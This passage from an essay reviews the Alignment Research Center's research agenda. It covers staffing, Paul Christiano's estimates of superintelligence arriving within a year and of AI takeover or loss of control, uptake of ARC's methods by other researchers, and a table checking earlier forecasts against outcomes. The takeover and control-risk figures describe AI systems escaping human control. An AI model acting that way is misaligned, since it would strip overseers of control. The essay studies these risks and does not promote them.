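People have complained for years that too few researchers work on the hard part of alignment. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven researchers when the company had about 400 employees. It found very little research that both addressed the core difficulties and had a plan that might solve them within five years. ARC can reasonably claim to address the core difficulties, but a plan with a 10% chance of success does little to answer the complaint about the lack of workable plans.

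### AI systems that do mathematics

ARC's researchers may also be preparing work that machines will soon do better. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe mathematics as already automated and expect AI research to follow, with much faster progress within a year or two. This description comes from podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of three lectures Christiano gave in November. Christiano planned another round of hiring researchers at ARC, which suggests that machines have not yet replaced its mathematicians.

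Time is short by Christiano's own estimates. In a November interview, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In September he had given 4% for loss of control. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano believes that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves. This need not contradict the 70–80% in his earlier post, because several methods together may succeed where each alone would probably fail.

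Christiano thinks ARC should not simply wait for AI systems that might solve alignment, because people will get the most out of AI on projects they have already turned into well-defined tasks. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and he wants to hire an "automation lead" to build better tools and get access to models and computing power. Some of ARC's problems, such as the one in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, suit this approach.

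Other problems, such as what counts as mechanistic and what form advice about a trained network should take, are harder to hand over to AI because ARC has not yet stated them precisely. If ARC can settle these questions, its early start could be valuable even if AI systems later do nearly all of the mathematics, but it may save only a few weeks if those systems become good at settling the questions too. Christiano's forecast that conceptual work will stay difficult for AI is therefore central to his case, and he offers it as a possibility without measuring it.

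### Who has used ARC's work

Other researchers have worked on ARC's problems more often than they have used its methods. Burns and colleagues, EleutherAI and Redwood Research all ran experiments on questions close to ELK, but they mostly used linear probes and other standard tools.

There are some exceptions. Parulekar and Liu reused ARC's benchmark for rare outputs, and Dunbar and Aaronson adapted the no-coincidence conjecture to neural networks. In the White-Box contest, Team Puffi used a form of cumulant propagation. The Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also helped fund the May 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues. The funding suggests that outsiders find the work promising, but it isn't evidence that anyone can use the results.

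ARC has not extended its main estimator to deep trained networks, so AI developers cannot yet apply it to language models.

At least one person claims to have gone further than ARC on AlgZoo, ARC's own collection of small trained networks. In a reply to *Returning to ARC*, the creator of a tool called ATLAS reports having completely explained a 432-parameter AlgZoo model that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. The AI-written summary gives an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights and the same figure from random sampling. Two independent calculations would normally differ slightly, so the exact match may only mean that both used the same inputs. The creator has offered to share the code with ARC but has kept it private, so outsiders cannot yet check the claim.

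ARC has also made its work hard to use by writing little about it. Matolcsi volunteered to describe the agenda soon after he joined in 2023, but kept putting it off because he could not explain the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He blames himself for much of the lack of writing that resulted. If a full-time researcher could not learn the plan well enough in over a year, outsiders had little chance of building on it. The newer problems are easier to share. In ARC's June overview, Winer suggests giving academics separate kinds of computation to study, such as transformers or systems from condensed-matter physics. He thinks the problems involving real-world data still require too much background to hand out.

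### Earlier forecasts

ARC's staff have often attached numbers or deadlines to their hopes, which makes it possible to compare some of them with events:

| When | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Christiano: 25–50%, then 50%, for finding an alignment algorithm with no plausible failure story | None found |
| December 2021 | Christiano: 25% for major progress on ELK within a year | ARC turned to heuristic arguments without a solution |
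| April 2022 | Xu: perhaps one in three for a complete solution to ELK | None found |
| Late 2022 | ARC: significant progress within six months on formalising explanations and on checking whether they account for an output | Both problems still open |
| 2023 to 2025 | Matolcsi's colleagues: usually 10–20% for the ambitious plan | Undecided |
| 2026 | ARC: the best contest entries would avoid sampling | Mostly variations on sampling in Phase 1 |
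| 2026 | Christiano: about 10% for the most ambitious goals | Undecided |

The first three forecasts do not show much overconfidence. Even if the three hopes had been independent, all of them would have failed about a quarter of the time, and they overlapped so much that one failure made the others likely. The falling percentages are also hard to compare, because Christiano's 10% has a deadline and covers more than the earlier questions about ELK did. The late 2022 forecast was more clearly wrong, because ARC expected quick progress on defining what it was looking for, which turned out to be one of the hardest parts.

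Christiano now says that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He does not name a result that would make him stop, though he says ARC is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training. He wrote this after the July attack on Hugging Face, so even six months would run into 2027.

ARC published little in the months after he wrote, and on 12 November 2026 the newest post on its blog was still Winer's overview from June. Christiano had planned to write more about why ARC might succeed, but that autumn his statement on joining the OpenAI board, his lectures and his interview with Patel were mainly about the near-term danger from AI. Publishing little for a few months is normal in mathematics and does not mean that the research has stalled.

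The AlgZoo models may provide an earlier test than any language model. Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone and that ARC cannot yet do it. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. A method that worked for only one task would impress him less, because it might depend on tricks that work nowhere else.
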